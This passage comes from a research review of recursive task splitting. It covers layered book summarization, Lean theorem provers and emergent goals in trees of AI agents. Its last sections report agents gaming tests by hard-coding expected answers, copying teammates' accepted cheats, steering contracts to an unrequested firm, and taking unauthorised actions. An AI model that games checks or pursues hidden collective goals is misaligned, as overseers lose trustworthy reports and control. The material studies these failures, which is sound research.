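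Suppose a short mystery novel has four parts. The two methods might produce these summaries:

| What happens | Summary of this part alone | Running summary after this part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clara, a doctor, moves to an island. At dinner, the mayor's brother Otto pours wine with his left hand. | Clara moves to an island and dines with the mayor's family. | Clara moves to an island and meets the mayor and his left-handed brother, Otto. |
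| 2. Someone stabs the mayor. | Someone stabs the mayor. | The same, plus the stabbing. |
| 3. Otto and his sister quarrel over the mayor's will. | Otto and his sister quarrel over the will. | Clara moves to an island. Someone stabs the mayor. His brother Otto and their sister quarrel over the will. |
| 4. The police find that the killer was left-handed. Clara thinks back to the dinner and accuses Otto, who confesses. | The killer was left-handed. Clara accuses Otto, who confesses. | The same, plus the accusation and the confession. |

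In hierarchical merging, the summary of part 1 is likely to omit Otto's left hand, because the call that produces it doesn't have access to part 4. The next layer might reduce parts 1 and 2 to "Clara moves to an island, where someone stabs the mayor", and parts 3 and 4 to "After a quarrel over the will, Clara accuses Otto of murder and he confesses". The root call could then output "Clara discovers that Otto killed the mayor over the will". This summary is coherent, but the novel never gives that motive, and the summary omits Clara's actual clue.

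With incremental updating, the model keeps the clue at first. After part 3, the summary is too long, and Otto's left hand has not yet affected the plot, so the model cuts it. When the model reaches part 4, it no longer has the detail it needs to explain why the dinner made Clara think of Otto.

The methods also differ in how often they rewrite the same material. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), a paper about merging search results, reports that merging N pieces one at a time until M remain can rewrite the earliest piece N − M times, while merging in pairs rewrites each piece about log₂(N/M) times. For a book of 64 chunks merged into one summary, that is 63 rewrites versus six. If each rewrite lost 3% of the facts, about 15% of those in the first chunk would survive 63 rewrites, and 83% would survive six. This example assumes equal losses, but an update can leave most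 of the running summary unchanged, while a merge that shortens ten summaries to the length of one has to drop most of their content.

### OpenAI's test of human supervision

OpenAI used book summarization to study how people could supervise work that is too long for them to check. A person who hasn't read a novel can't judge a summary of it, and reading the novel takes hours. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), which Christiano co-authored, describes the method as a form of amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task.

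A program cut each book into chunks that fitted into GPT-3's 2,048-token context. People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries, and further training rewarded the kind they preferred. The same model wrote the summaries at every level, usually making the text five to ten times shorter. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which covered some of the preceding plot. People had to read only a short text for each judgement, which would have cost more than fifty times as much without the layers.

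Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and slightly more than 15% received a 5. On average, they were much worse than summaries written by people. They also scored lower than the model's work on any individual step, a gap Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level.

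One error came from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model, given only that passage, summarized the request as a marriage proposal. Training supervisors judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step, so a supervisor one level up could have given full marks to a combined summary that accurately repeated the false proposal. The summary of the book can therefore be wrong even if supervisors carefully approve every step.

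A person with access to the whole tree can trace a suspicious statement back to the original passage. Omissions are harder to find because they leave no statement to trace. The team worried about mysteries, where a detail may become important only later, and about love or resentment that builds through many small hints, each too minor for a chapter summary.

Another test measured some of this loss by having a separate model answer questions about books and films using only the summaries. On a measure of how closely its wording matched reference answers, the model scored 21.0 with the summaries from one level below the root and 18.5 with the final summary. The final merge probably removed facts needed to answer some of the questions.

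### Coherence

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal et al., 2023) compared the two methods on 100 recent books averaging 190,000 tokens. Four annotators read GPT-4's summaries, but not the books, and marked anything confusing. For example, one summary mentioned "a mysterious man", and the annotator asked who he was. The annotators marked 840 problems in the incremental summaries and 353 in the hierarchical ones. The table shows the number of problems of each type per 100 sentences.

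| Type of error | Incremental | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained person, place or object | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Unexplained event | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Missing cause or motive | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Sudden jump in the story | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Repetition | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Irrelevant detail | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Contradiction | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Unclear or incorrect language | 0.82 | 0.71 |

They then had GPT-4 look for the same errors. The score is the percentage of sentences without any of them. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, Claude 2 scored 91.1 for hierarchical merging and 78.6 for incremental updating. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, incremental updating rose to 90.9, slightly above hierarchical merging at 90.3. An average book has 93 of the small chunks but only three of the large ones, so the model had far fewer chances to introduce errors into its running summary.

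When the annotators compared GPT-4's summaries directly, they preferred the incremental ones for detail in 83% of pairs and the hierarchical ones in 11%. But they preferred the hierarchical ones overall, by 54% to 44%.

The score does not measure whether a summary is accurate, because neither the annotators nor GPT-4 compared the summaries with the books. The score can even improve when a summary omits more information. If a summary mentions that the killer was left-handed and that Clara accuses Otto, a reader may ask how she knew. If the summary also omits that the killer was left-handed, it no longer raises that question and becomes more coherent.

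*Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) found that grouping the sources into a hierarchy made the summaries less complete and, by medical experts' own ratings, less factual, but the experts still preferred them.

### Claims checked by readers of the books

To measure the accuracy of book summaries, *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used 14 hired readers who had already read one or more of 26 novels from 2023 and 2024. Five models summarised each book by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers checked each claim and cited evidence from the text. Checking the five summaries of one book took about eleven hours. The figures below are percentages of claims.

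| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Partly supported | False | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

The average book had 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus could read many books in a single chunk. It led in accuracy, but the models differed in too many other ways to tell whether using fewer layers was the reason. GPT-4 Turbo also needed few chunks, usually one to three per book, yet it did no better than GPT-4, which needed about sixty.

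Of the 205 false claims that Kim and colleagues classified, 39% were about the state of a character or relationship and 32% were about events. Others gave a wrong cause, much like the false motive in Clara's story. In one summary, a former boyfriend became a suspect because the murders were meticulous, but in the novel he became one because he was abusive.

Readers could also notice omissions. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of summaries left out key events. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral left out important characters entirely in 23% of their summaries. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much space to the ending, a problem that came with using long chunks.

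Models were poor substitutes for the readers. On claims from seven of the books, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58 out of 1 at identifying false ones when given the entire book. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the entire book and 0.26 with only the passages that readers had cited. A parent call that receives a claim and a few supporting quotations may therefore have too little context to judge it. *LongNovel* (2026), a newer benchmark, likewise requires checkers to compare passages from different chapters.

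### Layers against a single reading

Many models can now read a whole novel at once. The theorem of Ao and colleagues implies that an ideal reader with the entire book can do at least as well as one with only summaries. But real models can lose track of a long text, and summarizing in layers might help with that.

*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) found that models were less faithful to the middle of a text than to its beginning or end. Both hierarchical merging and incremental updating made summaries less faithful overall. But in five of the six collections tested, the inputs averaged under 8,000 words, which the models could read without layers.

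Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested longer texts, including 194 novels averaging 133,000 tokens. They used Llama 3.1, which can read 128,000 tokens, and cut off anything beyond that when the model summarized a text in a single reading. On one automatic measure of agreement with the source, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 4.9 points lower on novels and 6.4 points lower on court documents with ordinary merging than with a single reading. The 70-billion-parameter model scored only 0.1 and 1.3 points lower. A second such measure showed almost no difference.

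Summaries made by merging agreed more closely with expert summaries than those made from a single reading, for both models and both kinds of text. This measure also depends on choosing the right events. On novels, the larger model scored 42.2 with merging and 35.2 with a single reading. Part of this difference may arise because the text was cut off in the single reading, which can remove a novel's ending.

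Other evidence also favours layers. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, found that splitting texts of 128,000 tokens improved summaries by models such as GPT-4o. They express the quality of the result, as a fraction of a perfect score, as a product:

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_merge × ρ_model.

The first factor is the best score an ideal merge could reach from perfect results for every chunk. The second measures how close the actual merge comes to that ideal, and the third measures the effect of mistakes on individual chunks. With values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the overall score is their product, 0.77. Better models can improve the last two factors, but they can't raise the overall score above the first.

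The first factor depends on the parent call's instructions. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and two calls receive 3, 8, 9 and 4, 6, 7. If each returns the second-smallest number in its own chunk, the parent gets 8 and 6 and can't recover the right answer, 4. If each is instead told to return its two smallest numbers, the parent can find it. For a novel, nobody can write an equally reliable instruction without knowing which details will matter.

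The study scored summaries by how much their wording overlapped with a reference summary, so a summary could score well and still contain false claims. The same limitation applies to the results of *NexusSum* (2025), a layered system whose book summaries scored higher than those of earlier methods on similarity to reference summaries.

A single reading is also an unreliable standard. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 classic books, both from the full text and from memory. The same two models then judged which summaries were more complete. They usually chose the full-text summaries, but sometimes chose the ones from memory for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, even though the model had room to write more.

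*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) tested running summaries with newer models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote stories using either a running summary or a structured record of the story as its memory. With the running summary, memory errors rose from 1.62 per 10,000 words in 20,000-word stories to 2.09 in 100,000-word stories. With the structured record, they stayed at about 1.1. GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned more plotlines as its stories got longer, and the structured record hardly helped.

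Summarizing in layers can therefore still make a summary less faithful, but how much less is uncertain with the best current models. Fu and colleagues didn't test layered summaries, and the direct comparisons use models from 2024 or earlier. Ou and Lapata's results suggest that layering does less harm with a stronger model. A single reading is probably safer for a book that fits easily into a model's context, but layers may recover more of the plot than they distort when the book is near or beyond that limit.

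### Giving merges the original text

In an ordinary merge, the parent receives a child's conclusion without the passage that supports it. Ou and Lapata tried two ways to restore text from the source. One added supporting source sentences to the summaries in each merge, and the other replaced the summaries with source sentences. The results below are for the larger model on novels, with a separate program choosing the sentences. For the last column, Ou and Lapata checked every claim in the summaries of one novel by hand.

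| Method | Agreement with the book | Agreement with an expert summary | Correct claims, one novel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 57.9 | 35.2 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary merging | 57.8 | 42.2 | 59.1 |
| Summaries and source sentences | 58.5 | 45.6 | 72.7 |
| Source sentences only | 59.7 | 23.5 | 48.8 |

Supporting sentences seem to help, but the evidence that they increase correct claims is weak because it comes from one novel. Summaries made from source sentences alone were poor because they gave too much space to minor scenes and casual dialogue. A summary can also stay close to the text and still miss the story. Another version that used only source passages scored 78.4 for agreement with the book but 21.8 for agreement with the expert summary.

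Each level selects passages only from those the level below selected, so the root cannot draw on the whole book. If the lowest level leaves out the sentence about Otto's hand, no later merge can recover it.

A model can find the right passage and still make a false claim. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) describes a model that found and cited a relevant passage, then made a claim that went beyond it. *Narrative World Model* (2026) points out that a retrieved passage may give the location an object had before someone moved it.

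A tree of summaries can also serve as an index to the book. *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (2026) found that, for answering questions about long documents, much of the benefit of such trees can come from leading the model to the right passages. In *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026), which tested short articles rather than books, a model that read only selected passages, roughly a quarter of the text, answered 81.0% of questions correctly. It did about as well with the full article.

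The root needs a question to guide this kind of search. If its input includes the fact that the killer was left-handed, it can search the book for left-handed characters and find the dinner scene. If an earlier merge has removed that fact too, nothing in the input prompts the search, even in a system that keeps the full text in a variable. The root would have to reread the book to find every omission of this kind.

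Hugh could ask a copy of himself why Clara suspected Otto, and in strong HCH he could include a pointer to the novel with the question. The merging systems tested here only pass summaries and selected passages upward on a fixed schedule, so their omissions are stronger evidence against fixed merging than against HCH. However, Hugh would still have to notice that there was a question he needed to ask.

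## Splitting proofs into subgoals with a formal checker

In formal mathematics, a proof checker can check every answer that a sub-call returns, whereas a call that merges two chapter summaries can't reliably check whether they are accurate. Recursive theorem proving therefore shows how a call tree behaves when the checker rejects every wrong answer.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A statement in Lean is as exact as any other code and can refer only to things already defined. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the theorem's assumptions or earlier theorems. It makes no difference how someone found the proof or how convincing it sounds. Most projects build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

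Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof. An author can state an intermediate claim, write `sorry` where its proof should go, and have Lean check the rest as if the claim were true. Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete.

### One theorem, split twice

Suppose a root call has to prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n, and can't write the whole proof in one go. It starts with an informal argument. Since n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), it is a product of three consecutive integers, at least one of which is even and one of which is a multiple of 3. The root turns this into an outline with two gaps, shown here in simplified notation:

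```
Theorem: 6 divides n³ − n
  Lemma A: 2 divides n³ − n     sorry
  Lemma B: 3 divides n³ − n     sorry
  A and B give the theorem, because 2 and 3 have no common factor
```

Lean checks the outline before A and B are proved. If it accepts the outline, proofs of A and B will complete the theorem. The step from A and B to the theorem is what the formal version of factored cognition calls an explanation, (s₁ and … and sₙ) implies s, except that here a program checks the implication.

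Each gap then becomes a separate theorem for a sub-call. Say one sub-call proves A immediately, but several attempts at B fail. Another call writes an outline for B with three gaps, one for each possible remainder when n is divided by 3. If n = 3k + 1, for example, n³ − n = 27k³ + 27k² + 6k, which is a multiple of 3. The other two cases are just as easy. The software replaces the placeholders with the finished proofs, and Lean checks the complete proof against the original theorem.

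The root could also have written a bad outline. If lemma A had been "4 divides n³ − n", Lean would still have accepted the outline, because any number divisible by both 3 and 4 is divisible by 6. But the lemma is false for n = 2, since 2³ − 2 = 6, and sub-calls could have tried forever to prove it. Lean would also have accepted an outline with the single lemma "6 divides n³ − n + 6". That lemma is true, but proving it is as hard as proving the theorem.

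### POETRY

*Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) introduced POETRY, which works this way in Isabelle, another proof assistant. At each level, POETRY searches for a proof outline that is complete except for gaps marked with the placeholder `sorry`. It then pauses that search and tries to prove each gap one level down. If it can't prove a gap, it goes back up and looks for a different outline. To train the model, the researchers cut human-written proofs into levels and replaced everything below each level with `sorry`.

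POETRY outperformed a model that was trained on the same proofs without the placeholders and had to write each proof step by step. Both had the same search settings and one attempt per theorem. On miniF2F, a collection of 488 mostly high-school competition problems, POETRY proved 42.2% and the step-by-step model 38.3%. On theorems from Isabelle's libraries, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points, because most of those proofs have a single level. For proofs with several levels, POETRY raised the success rate from 11.1% to 13.6%.

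One theorem about polynomials shows where the gain came from. The step-by-step model found the first two steps of a proof that would have worked, but it also explored other paths and ran out of time after ten minutes. POETRY proved the theorem in 71 seconds, using three outlines of at most four steps each.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used splitting mainly to produce training data. A general model, DeepSeek-V3, reasoned about a theorem in ordinary language and wrote a Lean outline with a gap for each subgoal's proof. A specialised 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to fill each gap, using the earlier subgoals as assumptions. When the prover had failed to prove the whole theorem but could fill every gap, the researchers joined the pieces into a complete proof. They used hundreds of these proofs, together with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning,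 to begin training a much larger prover.

This resembles a round of amplification and distillation, except that Lean rejects incorrect proofs before they can become training examples.

The finished model writes a whole proof in one call, so its budget is measured in attempts rather than recursion depth. It solved 82.4% of miniF2F's 244 test problems with 32 attempts each, and 88.9% with 8,192. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from a difficult undergraduate competition, it solved 49 of 658 with up to 1,024 attempts.

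Ren and colleagues don't report results for a model trained without the split proofs, so these scores don't show how much splitting helped. On the other half of miniF2F, however, DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover solved 90.2% of the problems by splitting them, close to the large model's 91.0%. Training included those problems, so neither figure predicts performance on new ones.

### Hilbert

Hilbert, a system by Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, splits theorems while it is trying to prove them, and can split each subgoal again. It combines a general reasoning model with a specialised prover:

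1. The prover makes four attempts at the theorem.
2. If they fail, the reasoning model looks up relevant theorems in Mathlib, writes an informal proof and turns it into an outline. It can try up to four outlines.
3. The reasoning model restates each gap as a separate theorem. Lean checks that these theorems together would prove the original.
4. The prover makes four attempts at each gap. If they fail, the reasoning model judges whether the claim is true, and revises the outline if it thinks the claim is false.
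5. If the claim seems true, the reasoning model tries to write a short proof itself.
6. Any gap that remains goes back to step 2, up to a recursion depth of five.

Step 4 is necessary because when Lean rejects an attempted proof, the lemma could be either false or merely hard to prove. The reasoning model can misjudge this, but its mistake can't make Lean accept a false lemma.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoning model, Hilbert solved 99.2% of the miniF2F test problems. It solved 70.0% of PutnamBench problems (462 of 660) when the researchers let it retry, and 55.9% in a run with one attempt per problem. A single attempt could still involve many model calls. Solved problems took a median of 817 calls and an average of 5,352, with a few hard problems raising the average.

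Unlike the recursive language model with Qwen3-Coder, Hilbert never did worse with greater depth. Its score on miniF2F rose from 75% at depth 0 to 98.4% at depth 2 and 98.7% at depth 3. But depth 0 was just the prover with four attempts, so the increase also reflects the addition of Gemini and much more computation. The same prover reached 92.2% with 8,192 attempts. Hilbert's whole design therefore gained about seven points over repeated attempts by its prover, and some of that gain may come from Gemini's knowledge of mathematics rather than from splitting proofs.

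Hilbert's results depended heavily on the reasoning model. With gpt-oss-120b instead of Gemini, it solved 13.3% of PutnamBench, about as much as the prover had solved alone. In 87% of the failures, gpt-oss-120b did not get past writing an outline, and reliable checking was little help without a workable one. Gemini's failures more often came later, 45% of them during attempts to prove subgoals.

### The leading provers of 2026

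*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench leaderboard as of January 2026, when the benchmark had 672 problems. These are some of the entries:

| System | Solved | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover | 668 | $1,400 limit, $68 on average |
| Aleph Prover | 637 | $400 limit, $54 on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on an H20 chip per problem |
| Aleph Prover | 500 | $100 limit, $23 on average |
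| Hilbert | 462 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| GPT-5 with Lean | 28 | 10 tool calls |

According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, Aleph had solved all 672 problems by August. It used about 18 lemmas per proof and cost about $74 per problem. The lemma count doesn't show that Aleph found the lemmas by recursive splitting, so the score is evidence for automated proving, not for recursion. The same applies to Axiom Prover, which led Lean's leaderboard of hard formalisation problems in September 2026 with 264 solved.

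Other systems do have documented recursive designs. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) brought POETRY's method to Lean. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) uses a recursive loop that revises the entire proof plan when an attempt fails. It solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition and proved 10 of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, while the best earlier open-source system proved 8. *Turing Agent* (2026) lets several agents work on independent subgoals at once, but only after Lean has verified that the subgoals imply the parent goal.

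If one subgoal fails, a system can keep the proofs of the others. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which helps with proofs about whether real-time systems meet their deadlines, gives an example in which a lemma splits into subgoals A and B. One sub-call proves A, but another fails to prove B. The parent keeps the proof of A, splits B into C and D, and rechecks the whole proof once sub-calls have proved C and D.

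Two studies from 2026 isolate the effect of splitting better than Hilbert's depth test does. The system in *ProofEvolve* (2026) solved 32 of 60 olympiad-style problems on average, but only 11 without splitting, using the same model and amount of computation. Its other two main methods mattered about as much. It solved 9 problems without repairing failed steps and 14 without reusing proved results.

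The gain was much smaller in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which allowed GPT-5.5 the same maximum number of model calls with and without splitting. On 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, splitting the main theorem raised the success rate from 15.1% to 18.3% in the first run. Over five runs, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 21.1% to 23.4%, or about nine more problems. A more elaborate tree search added only another three. These results give little reason to expect large gains from more complicated splitting unless the subgoals get better. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) also reports consistently low success from simply prompting models to split theorems.

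### Fermat, Riemann and Navier–Stokes

The best-documented use of a large tree of theorems on a famous problem is the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had a complete proof that a computer could check. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents produced one in 11 days. They proved 30,300 theorems, and the final proof used 29,500 of them.

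The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes it as keeping a single tree of mathematical statements, linked by Lean proofs, that people and AI agents can work on in parallel. This is close to recursive lemma splitting, though the agents also used theorems they had proved to reach harder ones. Splits were easier to find than they would be for an open problem, because a published proof already contains most of the main steps. Unlike isolated copies of Hugh, the agents could build on one another's results.

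The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence for recursion. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Neither account describes a tree of calls that split lemmas. The proof's length doesn't show that there was one, because any proof that long has to contain many lemmas, however they were found.

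Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, also came with a full formulation in Lean. That account doesn't mention recursive splitting either.

### Errors that cost time

With a checker, the formula pᴺ no longer applies, because Lean rejects wrong proofs and the system can try again. Suppose a proof has N gaps, each attempt at a gap succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and the system allows t attempts per gap. The chance of filling every gap is

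(1 − (1 − q)ᵗ)ᴺ.

If a proof has 127 gaps and each attempt by the prover has a 10% chance of filling a gap, a system that allows 50 attempts per gap completes the proof 52% of the time. Allowing 100 attempts raises this to 99.7%. The system needs ten attempts per gap on average, or about 1,270 in total, and Lean rejects roughly nine in ten of them.

A formal checker can pick out one correct proof from any number of wrong ones, which voting can't do. If the tree of subgoals still fails, it returns no proof instead of a false theorem.

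The formula assumes that q is above zero for every gap. A false lemma has q = 0, so extra attempts can't help, and the parent has to change the outline. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes limits that prevent failed branches from using unlimited computation, but a limit can also end work on a true lemma that only needed more attempts.

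### What a valid proof can leave wrong

Lean can't check whether a formal theorem means what its author intended. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. This makes "n − 1 + 1 = n" false for n = 0, though its author may think it obviously true for all natural numbers. Other mistakes make a theorem too easy to prove. If its assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

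Such mistakes occur even in benchmarks that researchers have used for years. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph produced counterexamples to 15 PutnamBench items. The competition asked people to prove true statements, so the formal versions were probably wrong.

A mistranslated lemma inside the tree is less dangerous because it can't change what the root proves. If a call writes "4 divides n³ − n" when it meant "2 divides n³ − n", the mistake may waste a lot of work, but every set of lemmas still has to imply its parent, all the way up to the original statement. The user's intent can therefore be lost only in the first translation into Lean. In the office tasks of Xu and colleagues, most restrictions disappeared at the first handoff too, but they could also be lost at later ones.

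The check of the Riemann proof shows how much work it takes to rule out the remaining problems. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the reviewers confirm four things:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code successfully.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. In such a large library, someone could otherwise hide a changed definition or an extra axiom.
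- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, in case Lean's own kernel had a bug.

The last precaution has a precedent. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) reports that Lean's official kernel once had a bug that affected its reliability, which developers fixed within four hours of its discovery. It also reports that one independent checker accepted the Riemann proof, which took months to find, in less than 28 minutes.

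### What carries over to HCH

Most questions people would ask HCH have no equivalent of Lean to check the answers. No program can prove that a room in Lyon is right for the charity's workshop, or that a research plan is wise. If a copy of Hugh returns a bad answer to such a question, the Hugh above him can check it only with his own judgement, which has the same weaknesses as the copy's. Hilbert can be wrong thousands of times per problem and still succeed because Lean rejects the errors, so its success rate doesn't show how reliable HCH would be.

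The results support part of the factored cognition hypothesis. Some of Hilbert's proofs run to thousands of lines, and its hardest miniF2F problems took more than 20 million tokens, far more than its models could read at once. So current models can find good splits for many hard mathematical problems. Wentworth was already more optimistic about this kind of problem, so the results do little to answer his doubts about real-world tasks.

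The difficulty of finding splits probably carries over to informal questions too. A theorem prover has an easier task than Hugh, because it can try an outline, have Lean check whether the pieces are sufficient, and easily start again. If gpt-oss-120b usually fails to produce a usable outline even with this help, there is no reason to expect it to divide up an informal question well. Some of its failures may come from difficulty writing Lean rather than planning, though, and Hugh would not have that difficulty.

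HCH could borrow the rule that a parent must show its subquestions are sufficient before anyone answers them. Hugh could ask a copy, "If we knew the answers to these three questions, would we know the answer to mine?" That might catch a missing step, but the copy could make the same mistake as Hugh. Subquestions in ordinary language could also change meaning between the check and the answer.

Tasks with partial checks fall in between. In verified programming, Lean can prove that code meets a formal specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* uses recursion only to prove theorems and lemmas, while a separate part of the system writes and revises definitions. A specification for the charity's booking software might forbid any payment before the committee approves it, and Lean could then check that the code obeys this rule. If the specification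 left the rule out, code that paid the deposit early could pass every check.

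## Searching for goals that belong to the whole tree

Lean can stop a tree from returning a false theorem, but it can't check what goal a tree is pursuing. A malign subcomputation of the kind Yudkowsky feared is possible in principle, but researchers need a description of what to look for before they can find out whether one has ever appeared in practice.

### What would count as a goal of the tree

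Tree-level goal pursuit means steady steering towards an outcome that neither the user's task nor any call considered alone accounts for. An experiment would have to show that:

- the tree reaches the same unrequested outcome across different subtasks
- it returns to that outcome after a disturbance
- single calls with the same information don't pursue the outcome.

Suppose the charity asks a tree to plan workshops in ten cities. In every city, most of the money goes to a firm called Duval, which the charity never mentioned and which is no better or cheaper than its competitors. When a researcher deletes Duval from the list of caterers, later calls hire it to supply chairs. A single agent given the same documents spreads the contracts among many firms. We could then reasonably say that the tree was steering money to Duval.

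The outcome has to be one that nobody asked for, because success at the assigned task reveals little about goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with a misaligned objective may still be helpful because helpfulness serves that objective.

A tree consists entirely of calls, so any call given its original handoff again will probably repeat its step. To compare the tree with single calls, researchers have to find out whether any call favours Duval when it must choose between Duval and an equally good firm.

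*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a more formal account. It treats a group as an agent if modelling the group as a single agent with its own goal correctly predicts what it does, even after its circumstances change. The simplest example in the paper is a common design for learning from rewards, in which a critic learns to predict the reward for each action and an actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but in a one-step version the pair provably behaves like a single agent that maximises reward, so a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has.

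The definition must exclude trivial goals, since even a stone "maximises" a function that gives every outcome the same value. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore require the group's behaviour to change with its circumstances. They prove that a group fails this requirement if every member follows a fixed policy, meaning one that would stay the same even if the consequences of the member's actions changed. They assume that the group-level description keeps all the information the members act on.

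The idea was tested in a simulation of five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. When the median vote decided, treating each country as one agent cut the prediction error by 88.6%. When a random citizen decided, treating countries this way made predictions 9.3% worse. The paper proposes using the method on networks of language models but does not do so.

### Four lookalikes

A tree could keep hiring Duval without having any goal of its own.

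| Explanation | What might have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A call misread a price, so Duval looked cheap | Run the task again and see whether the choice changes |
| Dropped restriction | The charity wanted no more than one contract per firm, but a handoff left this out | Put the restriction back and see whether the pattern disappears |
| A habit every copy has | The model favours the first name on a list, and Duval often comes first | Ask a single call to choose, with the list in different orders |
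| A goal planted by outside text | A web page told agents to hire Duval | Remove the page |

In MasDrift, the benchmark of office tasks, deeper hierarchies took more unauthorised actions. The benchmark doesn't measure whether those actions served a common goal, and a dropped restriction could easily be mistaken for one. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), one of four sub-agents was given a harmful goal, such as putting completion ahead of security, so any steering towards that goal would come from the researchers' instructions.

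*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains one shared policy for all the calls in a tree. If training gave that policy an unwanted tendency, every call would share it, and it could easily look like a goal of the whole tree.

A group can also strengthen a slight preference. If each call prefers Duval 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 independent calls will choose it about 98% of the time. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that agents playing a coordination game could amplify their individual biases, override them or develop new ones. The new biases are the most relevant here because no individual model had them, but the agents were peers in a game, and no parent divided up a task for them. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly the majority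 influenced each agent's opinion in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to matter less.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The largest of these studies, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), tested whether agents copy one another's cheating. It included 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. About 80% of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

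Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. If the test expected 7 where the right answer was 6, an agent could cheat by writing code that returned 7 for that input alone. The instructions forbade code that treated test inputs specially and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, an automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected", and agents could read their teammates' labelled code in a shared record. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

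That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the cheats came from live teammates, and a problem that tempted one agent to cheat probably tempted the others too. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained, and the effect was still large. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
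| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
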